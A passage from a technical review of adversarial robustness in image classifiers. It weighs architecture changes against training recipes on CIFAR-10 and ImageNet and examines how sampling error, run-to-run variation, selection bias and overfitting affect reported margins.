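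| WRN-70-16 | Generated images | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Bartoldson and colleagues hold the record. Their 500 million training samples came from three sets of 100 million generated images, some of which they used twice, and they mixed in one real image for every seven generated ones. Training took more than 10²¹ operations. The sizes of similar networks suggest that their network, WRN-94-16, has about 365 million parameters. By the formula above, training it took about 1,000 times as much computation as training a WRN-28-10 for 100 epochs. Its robust accuracy is 22 points higher.

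MeanSparse changes a network after training by replacing feature values close to their average with the average. Bunzel's July 2026 comparison lists a WRN-94-16 with the same clean accuracy at 75.3% under AutoAttack, which would be a new record. Croce and colleagues give 73.10%, probably because another attack found errors that AutoAttack missed. In their table, the redesigned WRN-70-16 has 68.94% robust accuracy with MeanSparse, 2.1 points lower than without it, so MeanSparse may do little except make AutoAttack less effective.

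All five entries are wide residual networks or modified versions of them, and none of the 75 robust models in the CIFAR-10 table comes from an automated architecture search. The record therefore depends on the training recipe, the data and the size of the network, with little contribution from architecture search. This does not prove that searched networks would do worse, because the table only includes models that researchers have submitted or shared.

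### The RobustResNet gain under different training

The results of Huang, Lu and colleagues show how much the benefit of a better architecture depends on the recipe. RobustResNet-A1, the smallest of their deep and narrow networks, needs about as many operations per image as WRN-28-10:

| Attack | Training | WRN-28-10 | RobustResNet-A1 | Architecture gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 | Plain adversarial loss | 52.44% | 57.62% | +5.18 |
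| PGD-20 | TRADES | 55.90% | 58.74% | +2.84 |
| PGD-20 | MART | 57.69% | 59.34% | +1.65 |
| AutoAttack | TRADES, 100 epochs | 51.66% | 54.42% | +2.76 |
| AutoAttack | Longer training with CutMix | 57.50% | 59.39% | +1.89 |
| AutoAttack | 500,000 extra images | 62.80% | 63.70% | +0.90 |

Under each attack, WRN-28-10's accuracy rises from row to row and A1's lead shrinks. Huang, Lu and colleagues conclude that the improvements "generalize well" to other losses. A1 is indeed more accurate in every comparison, but its lead with MART is less than a third of its lead with the plain loss.

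The larger RobustResNets follow a similar pattern. Under PGD-20, the plain loss gives the largest gain for all four sizes, between 4.9 and 5.5 points. MART gives the smallest gain for the three smaller networks, but A4, the largest, gains less with TRADES (3.5 points) than with MART (3.7).

### A two-by-two example

Taking the weakest and strongest of the AutoAttack recipes gives a complete version of the comparison described at the beginning:

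| AutoAttack accuracy | TRADES, 100 epochs | Strong recipe with extra images | Training gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **WRN-28-10** | 51.66% | 62.80% | +11.14 |
| **RobustResNet-A1** | 54.42% | 63.70% | +9.28 |
| **Architecture gain** | +2.76 | +0.90 | |

Better training adds 11.1 points of robust accuracy to WRN-28-10 and 9.3 to A1. Replacing WRN-28-10 with A1 adds 2.8 points with the weak training recipe and 0.9 with the strong one. If the two improvements were independent, making both changes would add 11.14 + 2.76 = 13.90 points. The actual gain is 63.70 − 51.66 = 12.04 points, so the gains overlap by about 1.9 points.

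The strong recipe leaves fewer errors to correct, but that explains only part of the overlap, because A1 also removes a smaller share of them. It removes 5.7% of WRN-28-10's errors under attack with the weak recipe (2.76 out of 48.34 points) and 2.4% with the strong recipe (0.90 out of 37.20).

A more serious weakness is that Huang, Lu and colleagues trained both networks in the left column but took the 62.80% in the right column from Gowal and colleagues. That is the best of the four results they list for WRN-28-10 with these photographs. Against the weakest, 59.53%, A1's lead would be 4.2 points. Gowal and colleagues may also have tuned their network more carefully than Huang, Lu and colleagues tuned their own baseline, which would make the architecture gain look smaller in the right column.

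The networks might also differ in small ways. Huang, Lu and colleagues cite Rebuffi and colleagues for using SiLU, a smooth activation function, so the WRN-28-10 that reached 57.50% may use it instead of the ReLU in the one that reached 51.66%.

Differences between teams can't be the whole explanation, because A1's lead also shrank in the experiments with the three losses, all of which Huang, Lu and colleagues ran. But the exact overlap comes from a single pair of networks, and measuring it properly would require one team to train both networks with both recipes several times.

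### Other designs whose lead shrinks

RobustResNet-A4 and WRN-70-16 provide a second, less complete example. A4 has 147 million parameters. One sentence in the paper gives 39.4 million, which appears to be A4's operation count in billions. Under AutoAttack, A4 leads WRN-70-16 by 3.5 points with basic TRADES training and by 1.0 with the longer recipe. Croce and colleagues also list a "WideResNet-A4" from the same paper at 65.79%, which is 0.1 points below the WRN-70-16 that Gowal and colleagues trained with extra photographs. A4 reached only 61.10% without extra images, so the WideResNet-A4 was almost certainly trained with them. The name leaves some doubt about whether this network uses the RobustResNet block or only its dimensions.

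After basic TRADES training, WRN-34-R had 1.6 points higher robust accuracy than WRN-28-10. With the extra photographs, it has 62.54% robust accuracy, 0.3 points lower than WRN-28-10, although it needs almost four times as many operations. The gain from Peng and colleagues' redesign on WRN-28-10 had already shrunk almost to zero with TRADES. On WRN-70-16 with generated images, the redesign added 0.4 points.

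Overfitting could explain these results. WRN-28-10 keeps most of its parameters in the last stage, which the newer designs shrink. If the extra parameters mainly help the network memorise a small training set, removing them would help more when images are scarce. Nobody has tested this directly, and overfitting would not explain gains that come from other parts of the RobustResNet block.

### Larger networks gain from better training

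Not every architectural change loses value as training improves. WRN-70-16 has about seven times the parameters and operations of WRN-28-10, and its advantage grows:

| Training | WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 | Gain from size |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 100 epochs | 51.66% | 52.80% | +1.14 |
| Longer training with CutMix | 57.50% | 60.07% | +2.57 |
| 500,000 extra photographs | 62.80% | 65.88% | +3.08 |
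| Generated images, newer generator | 67.31% | 70.69% | +3.38 |

The figures in the third row also appear on an early version of the RobustBench leaderboard. On CIFAR-100, the gain from a larger network is 0.9 points with basic TRADES training and 3.8 points with the generated images of Wang and colleagues.

The scaling formula does not predict this growth, because the benefit of a larger N in A/N^α does not depend on D. But Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the formula to networks that saw nearly every image only once, so it does not cover training that repeats the same 50,000 images hundreds of times. With so much repetition, a larger network may use its extra parameters to memorise the images.

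This also weakens one of the most striking results for RobustResNets, A1's lead over the much larger WRN-70-16 with basic TRADES training. With the longer recipe, WRN-70-16 is 0.7 points more robust than A1, and with the extra photographs it leads by 2.2 points, though A1 still needs far less computation. A2, the next size up, nearly matches WRN-70-16 when both use the longer recipe (60.00% against 60.07%), with about a quarter of the operations.

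Smooth activation functions also help more with better training. Huang, Lu and colleagues found that SiLU gave a meaningful improvement over ReLU with the longer recipe but not with basic training. This dependence on the training recipe may help explain why other teams disagree about smooth functions.

### Does architecture matter as much as training?

Huang, Lu and colleagues write that architectural components can affect robustness "as much as, if not more than, different AT [adversarial training] methods". This is plausible if "methods" means choices of loss. Replacing the plain loss with TRADES raised WRN-28-10's accuracy under PGD-20 by 3.5 points, and replacing it with MART raised it by 5.3. Replacing WRN-28-10 with A1 while keeping the plain loss raised accuracy by 5.2 points.

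Under the CW-40 attack, changing the architecture improves robust accuracy more than changing the loss. A1 gains 5.1 points with the plain loss, while TRADES and MART improve WRN-28-10 by about 2 points each.

The claim fails if "training" includes how long the network trains and on what data. Longer training with weight averaging and CutMix added 5.8 points to WRN-28-10's robust accuracy under AutoAttack, twice the gain from A1's architecture with basic training. Training with extra photographs added 11.1 points, four times A1's gain, and the recipe with generated images added 15.7. The most accurate RobustResNet that Huang, Lu and colleagues report without extra images, A4, has 61.10% robust accuracy. An ordinary WRN-28-10 with a quarter of A4's parameters scores 6.2 points higher when trained on generated images.

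These training gains require more computation than the architecture gain. A1's 2.8-point lead over WRN-28-10 after basic TRADES training requires almost no extra computation. Training for 400 epochs instead of 100 takes four times as much, and generating millions of images adds more. Changing the architecture would therefore help someone who has only enough computing power for a short training run on CIFAR-10 more than someone with a lot of it, who would gain most from more images and a larger network.

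## Whether the gains carry over to ImageNet

Nearly all the results so far come from 32×32 images. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, and networks usually process them at 224×224 pixels. The usual perturbation budget is 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 budget.

Adversarial training on ImageNet takes too much computation for most architecture searches. An epoch on ImageNet has about 26 times as many images as one on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-50 needs 4.1 billion operations per image, slightly fewer than WRN-28-10 needs on CIFAR-10, so one epoch takes about 20 times as much computation. Guo and colleagues note that full adversarial training on ImageNet had occupied hundreds of graphics cards for several days. Finetuning 1,000 candidates there, as they did to find RobNet, would take far more computation than most research groups have. Researchers therefore transfer a design they found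 on small images, or test hand-made changes with a form of training that needs less computation.

### RobNet at full size

Guo and colleagues transferred their design. They built a version of RobNet-large with 12.8 million parameters and trained it with the "free" method, a faster variant of adversarial training. Three residual networks had the same training, and PGD attacked all four with a budget of 4/255:

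| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 60.20% | 32.76% | 31.81% |
| ResNet-101 | 42.5 | 63.34% | 35.38% | 34.32% |
| ResNet-152 | 58.2 | 64.44% | 36.99% | 35.99% |
| RobNet-large | 12.8 | 61.26% | 37.16% | 37.14% |

Under PGD-100, RobNet-large leads ResNet-50 by 5.3 points with about half the parameters. It leads ResNet-152 by 1.2 points with less than a quarter of the parameters, but its clean accuracy is 3.2 points lower. The comparison again leaves out DenseNet-121 and wide residual networks.

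Increasing the attack from 10 to 100 steps lowered the robust accuracy of each residual network by about one point, but lowered RobNet-large's by only 0.02. Most of RobNet-large's lead over ResNet-152 appears only with those extra steps. Either PGD had already found nearly every adversarial example it could after ten steps, or it was stuck, and there is no AutoAttack result to show which.

Better training again closes the gap between ResNet-50 and RobNet-large. An appendix to *RobArch* lists a ResNet-50 that Salman and colleagues trained with ordinary multi-step adversarial training. Its accuracy under PGD-100 is 38.96%, 7.2 points higher than that of the ResNet-50 in the table above and 1.8 points higher than that of RobNet-large. RobNet-large might also improve with that training, but the appendix gives only its original result.

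### RobArch and the 5-8-13-1 layout

For *RobArch*, Peng's team tested hand-made changes directly on ImageNet by training more than 150 networks, most of them variants of ResNet-50 with about 26 million parameters. ResNet-50 has a stem, which shrinks the image to a quarter of its height and width, followed by four stages of 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks.

To keep the training time for so many networks manageable, the team trained each one for 15 epochs on images from a one-step attack, which takes under 13 hours for a ResNet-50. They also gave three of the networks full adversarial training and found the same ranking, with similar gaps. Three is a small sample for checking a method used on 150 networks, and one-step training sometimes fails completely. A network with a 5×5 filter in the stem instead of the usual 7×7 had 59.6% clean accuracy but only 0.1% under PGD-10. The recommendation to keep the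 7×7 filter may therefore apply only to this kind of training.

Networks with three and four stages were about equally robust, and those with five or six were less robust. The best four-stage layout, with 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks, raised accuracy under PGD-10 from 30.4% to 33.3% with almost no change in the parameter count. Blocks in the last stage are again the largest, so removing two of them frees enough parameters for 13 extra blocks earlier in the network.

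As in wide residual networks, the earlier blocks need as much arithmetic as the later ones, so this layout, which has 11 more blocks than ResNet-50, needs over 50% more operations. Comparing the 1-1-15-1 and 10-2-2-4 networks controls for this, since both have 18 blocks and about 26 million parameters. The first has 31.5% accuracy under PGD-10 and the second 30.3%, which suggests that a shallow last stage helps even without extra computation. Each of the six networks with one block in the last stage was more robust than any of the seven with four blocks there.

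### Good choices that do not add up

Three changes to the width of ResNet-50 each improved its accuracy under PGD-10 when the team made them separately:

| Change | PGD-10 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.43% | |
| Wider 3×3 convolutions in the first two stages | 31.26% | +0.83 |
| Channels split into two groups | 32.09% | +1.66 |
| Width grows by 1.5 per stage instead of 2 | 32.04% | +1.61 |
| All three | 31.04% | +0.61 |

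All three changes together add 0.6 points, less than any one of them alone. If the changes were independent, they would add 4.1 points. A search that picks the best option for each part separately, without testing the combination, could therefore choose a poor network.

The team dealt with this by adding changes one at a time and keeping only those that still helped. The resulting networks then had full adversarial training. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, list operation counts for several of them, which makes a fuller comparison possible:

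| Network | Parameters (millions) | Operations (billions) | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 4.1 | 63.87% | 34.96% |
| XCiT-S12 | 26 | 4.8 | 72.34% | 41.78% |
| RobArch-S | 26 | 6.3 | 70.17% | 44.14% |
| ResNet-101 | 45 | 7.9 | 67.06% | 39.78% |
| WRN-50-2 | 69 | 11.4 | 68.41% | 38.14% |
| XCiT-L12 | 104 | 19.0 | 73.76% | 47.60% |
| RobArch-L | 104 | 25.7 | 73.44% | 48.94% |

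RobArch-S has 9.2 points higher robust accuracy than ResNet-50 with the same number of parameters. It needs about 50% more operations, but the extra computation cannot be the main reason for its lead, because it also beats ResNet-101 by 4.4 points and WRN-50-2 by 6.0 while needing less computation than either.

XCiT is a family of vision transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to combine information from across the image. RobArch-S and RobArch-L outperform XCiT networks of the same size by 2.4 and 1.3 points. These leads are harder to attribute to the architecture because the XCiT networks were trained against a one-step attack and the RobArch networks against a three-step attack.

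### Robust Principles across datasets and training methods

In *Robust Principles*, Peng and colleagues later reduced RobArch's 18 guidelines to three: a suitable ratio of width to depth, a convolutional stem that shrinks the image more gradually, and blocks with squeeze-and-excitation and a smooth activation function. Their three redesigned ImageNet networks have exactly the same clean and AutoAttack accuracies as the three sizes of RobArch, so the paper does not independently confirm RobArch's AutoAttack results.

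Peng and colleagues used the one-step method to train the network three times at each step of the ResNet-50 redesign. The new depths and widths added 3.3 points to accuracy under PGD-10, the more gradual stem 1.0, squeeze-and-excitation 1.5 and the smooth activation function SiLU 3.2. The standard deviations were about 0.3 points or less, so all four gains are larger than the variation between runs. The stem had added 2.5 points when it was the only change to ResNet-50, so part of its benefit overlaps with that of the new depths and widths.

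The team also applied the rules on CIFAR-10. These are the architecture gains under AutoAttack, in percentage points:

| Training | ResNet-50 | WRN-28-10 | WRN-34-12 | WRN-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial loss | +0.97 | +3.51 | +2.43 | +1.94 |
| TRADES | +1.32 | +0.31 | not tested | not tested |
| MART | +2.02 | +0.51 | not tested | not tested |
| 1 million generated images | not tested | +3.45 | +2.88 | +1.31 |
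| 50 million generated images | not tested | not tested | not tested | +0.38 |

Robust accuracy rises in every case, including on CIFAR-100, where the gains range from 0.2 to 3.0 points. But the claimed improvement of 1 to 3 points does not hold for WRN-28-10 with TRADES or MART, or for WRN-70-16 with 50 million images. The effect is also much smaller than on ImageNet. With the plain loss, redesigning ResNet-50 added 9.2 points on ImageNet and 1.0 on CIFAR-10.

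Better training tends to shrink an architecture's lead, but the results with one million generated images are an exception. Adding the images raised WRN-28-10 from 48.5% to 61.7%, yet the redesign still added about 3.5 points. SiLU may be part of the reason, since Huang, Lu and colleagues found that it helped more with longer training. For WRN-70-16, the lead did shrink as training improved.

### Replacing patches with a convolutional stem

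The one-step training in the RobArch experiments worked poorly for some networks. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that borrows several ideas from transformers, reached only 21.4% clean accuracy and 10.5% under PGD-10. Singh and colleagues trained the same network to 72.4% clean accuracy and 48.6% under AutoAttack, more than RobArch-S.

Their main architectural change was to the stem, the part of the network that first processes the image. In a vision transformer such as ViT-S, the stem cuts the image into separate patches of 16×16 pixels and converts each into a list of numbers in one step. ConvNeXt does the same with 4×4 patches. Singh and colleagues replaced this step with a stack of 3×3 convolutions, each of which halves the height and width, using two for ConvNeXt and four for ViT to match the original reduction. The filters overlap, so neighbouring regions share information from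 the start. The new stem adds 8% to the operations of ViT-S and 3% to those of ConvNeXt-T.

They trained each version against a two-step attack and then improved the recipe in three stages. These are the accuracies under AutoAttack:

| Training recipe | ConvNeXt-T, patches | ConvNeXt-T, new stem | ViT-S, patches | ViT-S, new stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, 50 epochs | 37.1% | 37.6% | 31.8% | 34.4% |
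| Standard training first | 41.6% | 42.2% | 39.1% | 44.3% |
| Heavy augmentation added | 46.5% | 47.5% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| 300 epochs instead of 50 | 48.6% | 49.5% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

The stem adds 0.5 to 1.0 points to ConvNeXt-T and 2.6 to 5.2 points to ViT-S. The three changes to training together add 11.5 to 13.7 points, depending on the network. For ViT-S, the stem adds more with the best recipe than with the basic one, so better training does not necessarily reduce the gain from the stem.

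"Standard training first" means starting adversarial training from a network that already classifies unaltered ImageNet photographs well. It uses no extra images, and starting from a network trained on a larger collection brought no further benefit. It also makes it possible to use heavy augmentation, which distorts, mixes and partly erases the training images. When Singh and colleagues tried heavy augmentation on a ConvNeXt with random starting weights, training failed. Augmentation helped ConvNeXt-T by about five points but did almost nothing for ViT-S in 50 epochs.

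The comparison of stems is not perfectly controlled. No pretrained networks with the new stem existed, so Singh and colleagues took the pretrained patch versions, replaced the stem and gave them up to 100 more epochs of standard training. The resulting networks were slightly less accurate on clean images than the patch versions, so the extra training probably doesn't explain their better robustness.

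The stem's benefit under AutoAttack also depends on model size. After 50 epochs with the full recipe, the stem added 2.6 points to ViT-B, which has 87 million parameters, but no more than 0.1 to the two larger ConvNeXts.

### Attacks that training did not include

All these networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Singh and colleagues also ran AutoAttack with limits on the ℓ2 norm and on the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. The ℓ1 limit favours large changes to a few pixels. Here the stem made a much bigger difference, as these results after 300 epochs show:

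| Network | ℓ2, patches | ℓ2, new stem | ℓ1, patches | ℓ1, new stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 38.0% | 48.4% | 14.9% | 24.5% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 36.6% | 49.2% | 14.9% | 27.9% |
| ViT-S | 37.5% | 50.4% | 15.1% | 26.7% |

Isotropic ConvNeXt divides the image as ViT does but uses convolutions instead of attention. The gain of 10 to 13 points in all three networks suggests that the stem matters more here than the choice between attention and convolution.

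Even this gain depends on the training. After standard pretraining and light augmentation, ConvNeXt-T had 42.4% accuracy under the ℓ2 attack with either stem. With heavy augmentation, its accuracy fell to 38.1% with the patch stem and rose to 47.8% with the other stem. The stem's effect was small in the largest networks. It added 1.5 points to ConvNeXt-B under ℓ2 attacks and 1.1 under ℓ1 attacks, while ViT-B gained 2.2 points under ℓ2 attacks and lost 1.9 under ℓ1 attacks. Singh and colleagues do not know why the stem helps.

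RobArch's changes also help against attacks it wasn't trained on. Under the ℓ2 attack, Singh and colleagues measured 39.9% accuracy for RobArch-S and 18.9% for ResNet-50. The most robust network under ℓ∞ attacks may not be the most robust under others. With the new stem and 250 epochs of two-step training, ConvNeXt-B leads ViT-B by 1.5 points under ℓ∞ attacks but trails it by 7.2 under ℓ2 and 8.7 under ℓ1.

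### What produced the best results of 2023

Singh and colleagues' most robust network, a ConvNeXt-B with the new stem, reached 56.3% under AutoAttack. The previous best, a ViT-B that Rebuffi and colleagues trained for 300 epochs, reached 53.5%. ConvNeXt-B reached 54.3% with a patch stem after 50 epochs. The new stem added less than 0.1 points, training for 250 epochs instead of 50 added 1.8, and a third attack step added 0.1. The rest of the lead must come from the choice of ConvNeXt, the pretraining and the augmentation, whose effects this comparison does not separate.

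Enlarging the test images from 224 to 256 pixels raised the two-step version's robust accuracy from 56.1% to 57.3%, even though it gave the attacker more pixels to change. These results are from 2023, and newer networks may well have surpassed them.

ConvNeXt-T with the new stem and three-step training reached 50.2%, beating RobArch-L with less than a fifth of the operations. This does not show that ConvNeXt is the better architecture, because RobArch did not have the pretraining and heavy augmentation that raised ConvNeXt's accuracy. From random weights and with light augmentation, ConvNeXt-T reached only 37.6%, well below RobArch-S, although it also trained for fewer epochs against a weaker attack. These experiments do not show how much RobArch would gain from the same pretraining and augmentation.

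### Which design rules recur

A small last stage has the broadest support. In experiments by three teams, it improved wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The best way to distribute the other blocks differs. Huang, Lu and colleagues recommend equal depth in the first two of three stages, whereas RobArch has four stages and increases depth over the first three. A small last stage is not essential, since ViT repeats the same block throughout and still reaches 54.7% on ImageNet.

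Downsampling the image gradually and with overlap helped both ResNet-50 and ViT-S. When Peng and colleagues increased the overlap between patches in ResNet-50, accuracy rose steadily. The best filter size for the stem is less clear. RobArch's guidelines favour 7×7, but Singh and colleagues got their best results against ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks with 3×3.

Several other rules depend on the dataset or the recipe:

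- **Dense connections.** Guo and colleagues associated them with robustness on CIFAR-10. In *RobArch*, feeding each block the outputs of several earlier blocks added at most 0.3 points on ImageNet and sometimes lowered accuracy.
- **Squeeze-and-excitation.** The ordinary version added 2.1 points to ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but its results on CIFAR-10 were mixed.
- **Smooth activation functions.** SiLU added 3.5 points to ResNet-50 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, Huang, Lu and colleagues found that its benefit depended on whether weight decay also applied to the scaling parameters of batch normalisation.
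- **Activation functions with learned parameters.** These beat SiLU in WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 but not in ResNet-18. On ImageNet, the best of them was 0.3 points worse than SiLU at the usual budget and 0.7 points better at 8/255.

The best ImageNet networks are not necessarily the most robust on small images either. Singh and colleagues adapted their ConvNeXt-B to CIFAR-10, where it reached 58.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. WRN-28-10 has less than half the parameters and reaches 67.3% when trained on generated images.

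## What a margin of a few percentage points establishes

The margins in this literature range from about one to twelve percentage points, and they come from different attacks, recipes and baselines. The table lists the main ones. Each margin is the change in accuracy under the named attack when researchers replaced the old network with the new one. In a matched retest, researchers compared the same two networks again with a different recipe, or another team repeated the comparison. A dash marks a missing figure or retest.

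| Old network → new network | Training | Attack | Parameters (millions) | Margin | Matched retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 → RobNet-free | plain adversarial | PGD-100 | 7.0 → 5.5 | +5.1 | +1.2, another team |
| WRN-28-10 → RobNet-large-v2 | plain adversarial | PGD-20 | 36.5 → 33.4 | +3.4 | −3.1, another team, TRADES |
| PC-DARTS → ensemble of random cells | standard | PGD-10 | – | +11.8 | – |
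| NSGA-Net → NERO-Net | standard | FGSM | 3.4 → 26.7 | +6.8 | −6.0, same team, adversarial training and AutoAttack |
| P-DARTS → AdvRush | plain adversarial | AutoAttack | 3.4 → 4.2 | +1.5 | +0.8, another team |
| P-DARTS → ARNAS | plain adversarial | AutoAttack | 3.4 → 4.5 | +4.1 | – |
| Random search → local search, NAS-Bench-201 | plain adversarial | PGD-20 | – | +1.0 | – |
| WRN-34-12 → WRN-34-R | TRADES | AutoAttack | 66.5 → 68.1 | +1.6 | +1.3, another team |
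| WRN-28-10 → RobustResNet-A1 | TRADES | PGD-20 | 36.5 → 19.2 | +2.8 | +1.7, same team, MART |
| WRN-28-10 → *Robust Principles* redesign | plain adversarial | AutoAttack | 37 → 37 | +3.5 | +0.3, same team, TRADES |
| ResNet-50 → RobArch-S, ImageNet | plain adversarial | AutoAttack | 26 → 26 | +9.2 | – |
| ViT-S → ViT-S with new stem, ImageNet | plain adversarial | AutoAttack | – | +4.1 | – |

Another team retrained both networks in only three of these cases. WRN-34-R kept most of its lead, RobNet-free lost three quarters of its lead, and RobNet-large-v2 fell behind. The AdvRush retest and ARNAS's margin both rely on a reused figure for P-DARTS.

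### Sampling error

The test images are a sample of all the pictures a network might face. If a network's true robust accuracy is p and the test uses n images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of a measured robust accuracy is 0.5 percentage points when the true value is 50% and the test set has 10,000 examples. If the results for two networks are independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or 0.7 points, and the 95% interval is about ±1.4 points.

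In practice, researchers usually test both networks on the same images, and a picture that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. Only the images on which the networks disagree affect the margin. Let b be the number that only the new network classifies correctly under attack, and c the number that only the old one does. Then, for a small margin,

$$\text{margin} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

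If the networks disagree on 20% of 10,000 images, b + c is 2,000 and the 95% interval shrinks to ±0.9 points. A one-point lead then means that the new network is right on 1,050 of those 2,000 images and the old one is right on the other 950. Two networks with 50% accuracy and independent errors would disagree on half the images, and the formula would give ±1.4 points again. Readers can't tell from overall accuracies how often two networks disagree, so without the image-by-image results they have to assume the wider interval.

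Smaller tests are much less precise:

| Test images | Standard error, one network | 95% interval for the margin, independent results | 95% interval for the margin, 20% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5 | ±1.4 | ±0.9 |
| 2,500 | 1.0 | ±2.8 | ±1.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | ±4.4 | ±2.8 |

Recent papers still report tests on limited numbers of images. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports AutoAttack results on 1,024 images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a fixed quarter of the CIFAR test images to save computation, and argues that this does not affect comparisons because every model gets the same test. Using the same images makes the comparison fairer, but the margin still has twice the sampling error it would have on the full test set.

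Most of the margins in the first table exceed 1.4 points, so sampling error probably doesn't explain them. RobNet-large-v2's lead over WRN-28-10 and its later deficit both lie far outside the interval, so each team was probably right about the networks it trained. The interval accounts only for the choice of test images, not for changes in the training recipe, which produce different networks.

### Variation between training runs

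Training starts from random weights and takes the images in random order, so each run gives a slightly different network. Huang, Lu and colleagues trained each network in their main comparison three times, and the standard deviations of robust accuracy ranged from 0.02 to 0.40 points. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), which trains WRN-28-10 with fast one-step methods, reports standard deviations of 0.24 to 0.58 points under AutoAttack for the methods that worked at the usual budget.

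If the standard deviation is 0.3 points for each network, the margin between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.42 points and a 95% interval of ±0.8. Combining this with the paired sampling error gives about ±1.2. That slightly overstates the uncertainty, because part of the variation between runs comes from the limited number of test images, but a one-point margin between single runs is still weak evidence.

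Averaging three runs reduces noise, but three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The best one-step method in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reached 42.43% under AutoAttack and the next best reached 41.65%, with standard deviations of 0.58 and 0.45. The 0.8-point lead has a 95% interval of about ±1.2, so it could be due to chance.

Similar problems affect other comparisons of image classifiers. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) re-examined published results on how often vision models make the same mistakes, and found that many of the reported differences were not statistically reliable. It recommends that benchmarks report confidence intervals and show how stable their rankings are. Error consistency is a particularly noisy measure, but the advice applies equally to robust accuracy.

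### The luckiest of many candidates

A search picks the candidate with the highest score, which tends to be one that random noise has raised. Suppose 1,000 candidates are equally robust and each measurement has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The highest of the 1,000 scores will on average be 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will look about one point better than a typical candidate. The best of 100 will look 0.75 points better, and the best of 5 will look 0.35 points better.

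Picking the candidate with the highest score tends to overstate its accuracy. This bias grows slowly with the number of candidates but in direct proportion to the noise in their scores. If a search scores its candidates on only 1,000 images, and any two candidates disagree on 20% of them, each score has about one percentage point of noise that it doesn't share with the others. The luckiest of 1,000 equally accurate candidates will look about three points better than average.

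Retraining the winner from new random weights, and testing it on images that played no part in the selection, exposes the bias. In the example, the expected lead falls to zero. If the candidates do differ, part of the lead survives:

$$\text{share that survives} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

Here τ is the standard deviation of the candidates' true accuracies, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If both are 0.3 points, the best of 1,000 candidates will appear to lead the average by 1.4 points, but its lead will shrink to about 0.7 points after retraining.

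Selection bias probably explains little of RobNet-free's lead, because Guo and colleagues chose it from only 68 finetuned candidates and retrained it from scratch for the final comparison. Luck may matter more for AdvRush, whose published network was the best of five.

Researchers also choose which checkpoint to report, and choosing the one with the highest robust accuracy on the test set biases the reported figure upwards. In Rice, Wong and Kolter's study of overfitting, the ResNet-18 checkpoint that did best on the test set had 53.3% robust accuracy, and one chosen with 1,000 held-out images had 53.1%. The choice between an early checkpoint and the last one mattered far more than this difference of 0.2 percentage points.

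### When training stops

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues with a wide residual network, apparently WRN-28-10. They trained it for 200 epochs, cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150, and tested it with ten PGD steps throughout. Robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% because of robust overfitting. Stopping at the peak would therefore have given 8.2 points more robust accuracy than training to the end, with the same network and training run.

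The drop also occurred on other datasets:

| Dataset | Budget | Best checkpoint | Average of last five epochs | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

For ImageNet, Rice and colleagues continued training a published network that its designers had stopped earlier.

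Guo and colleagues used the same schedule, and their WRN-28-10 finished close to the 48.6% that Rice and colleagues found at the end of training. This supports the suspicion that overfitting lowered its robust accuracy in the RobNet comparison, but doesn't show how much the RobNets lost to overfitting. If every network had lost the same amount, the margins would have been unaffected.

Early stopping also removed a lead that researchers had credited to a better loss. TRADES had reported a robust accuracy of 56.6% under PGD-20. Plain adversarial training reached 57.7% under the same attack at its best checkpoint. The TRADES code already stopped training soon after the first learning rate cut. When Rice and colleagues let training continue, robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%.

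Robust accuracy at the last checkpoint can also be erratic. When Rice and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with 500,000 extra images, it averaged 52.9% over the last five epochs, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. Stopping such a run one epoch earlier or later could change the result by as much as the margin claimed for RobNet.

### Weight decay and other small settings

*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) lists the settings of 21 adversarial training methods for CIFAR-10. Training lasted from 30 to 300 epochs, batches held from 32 to 256 images, and weight decay was 0.0001 in four methods, 0.0002 in nine and 0.0005 in eight. Papers often compared such methods without matching these settings.

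To measure the effect of weight decay, Pang and colleagues trained WRN-34-10 with the plain adversarial loss and kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy under PGD-10:

| Weight decay | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

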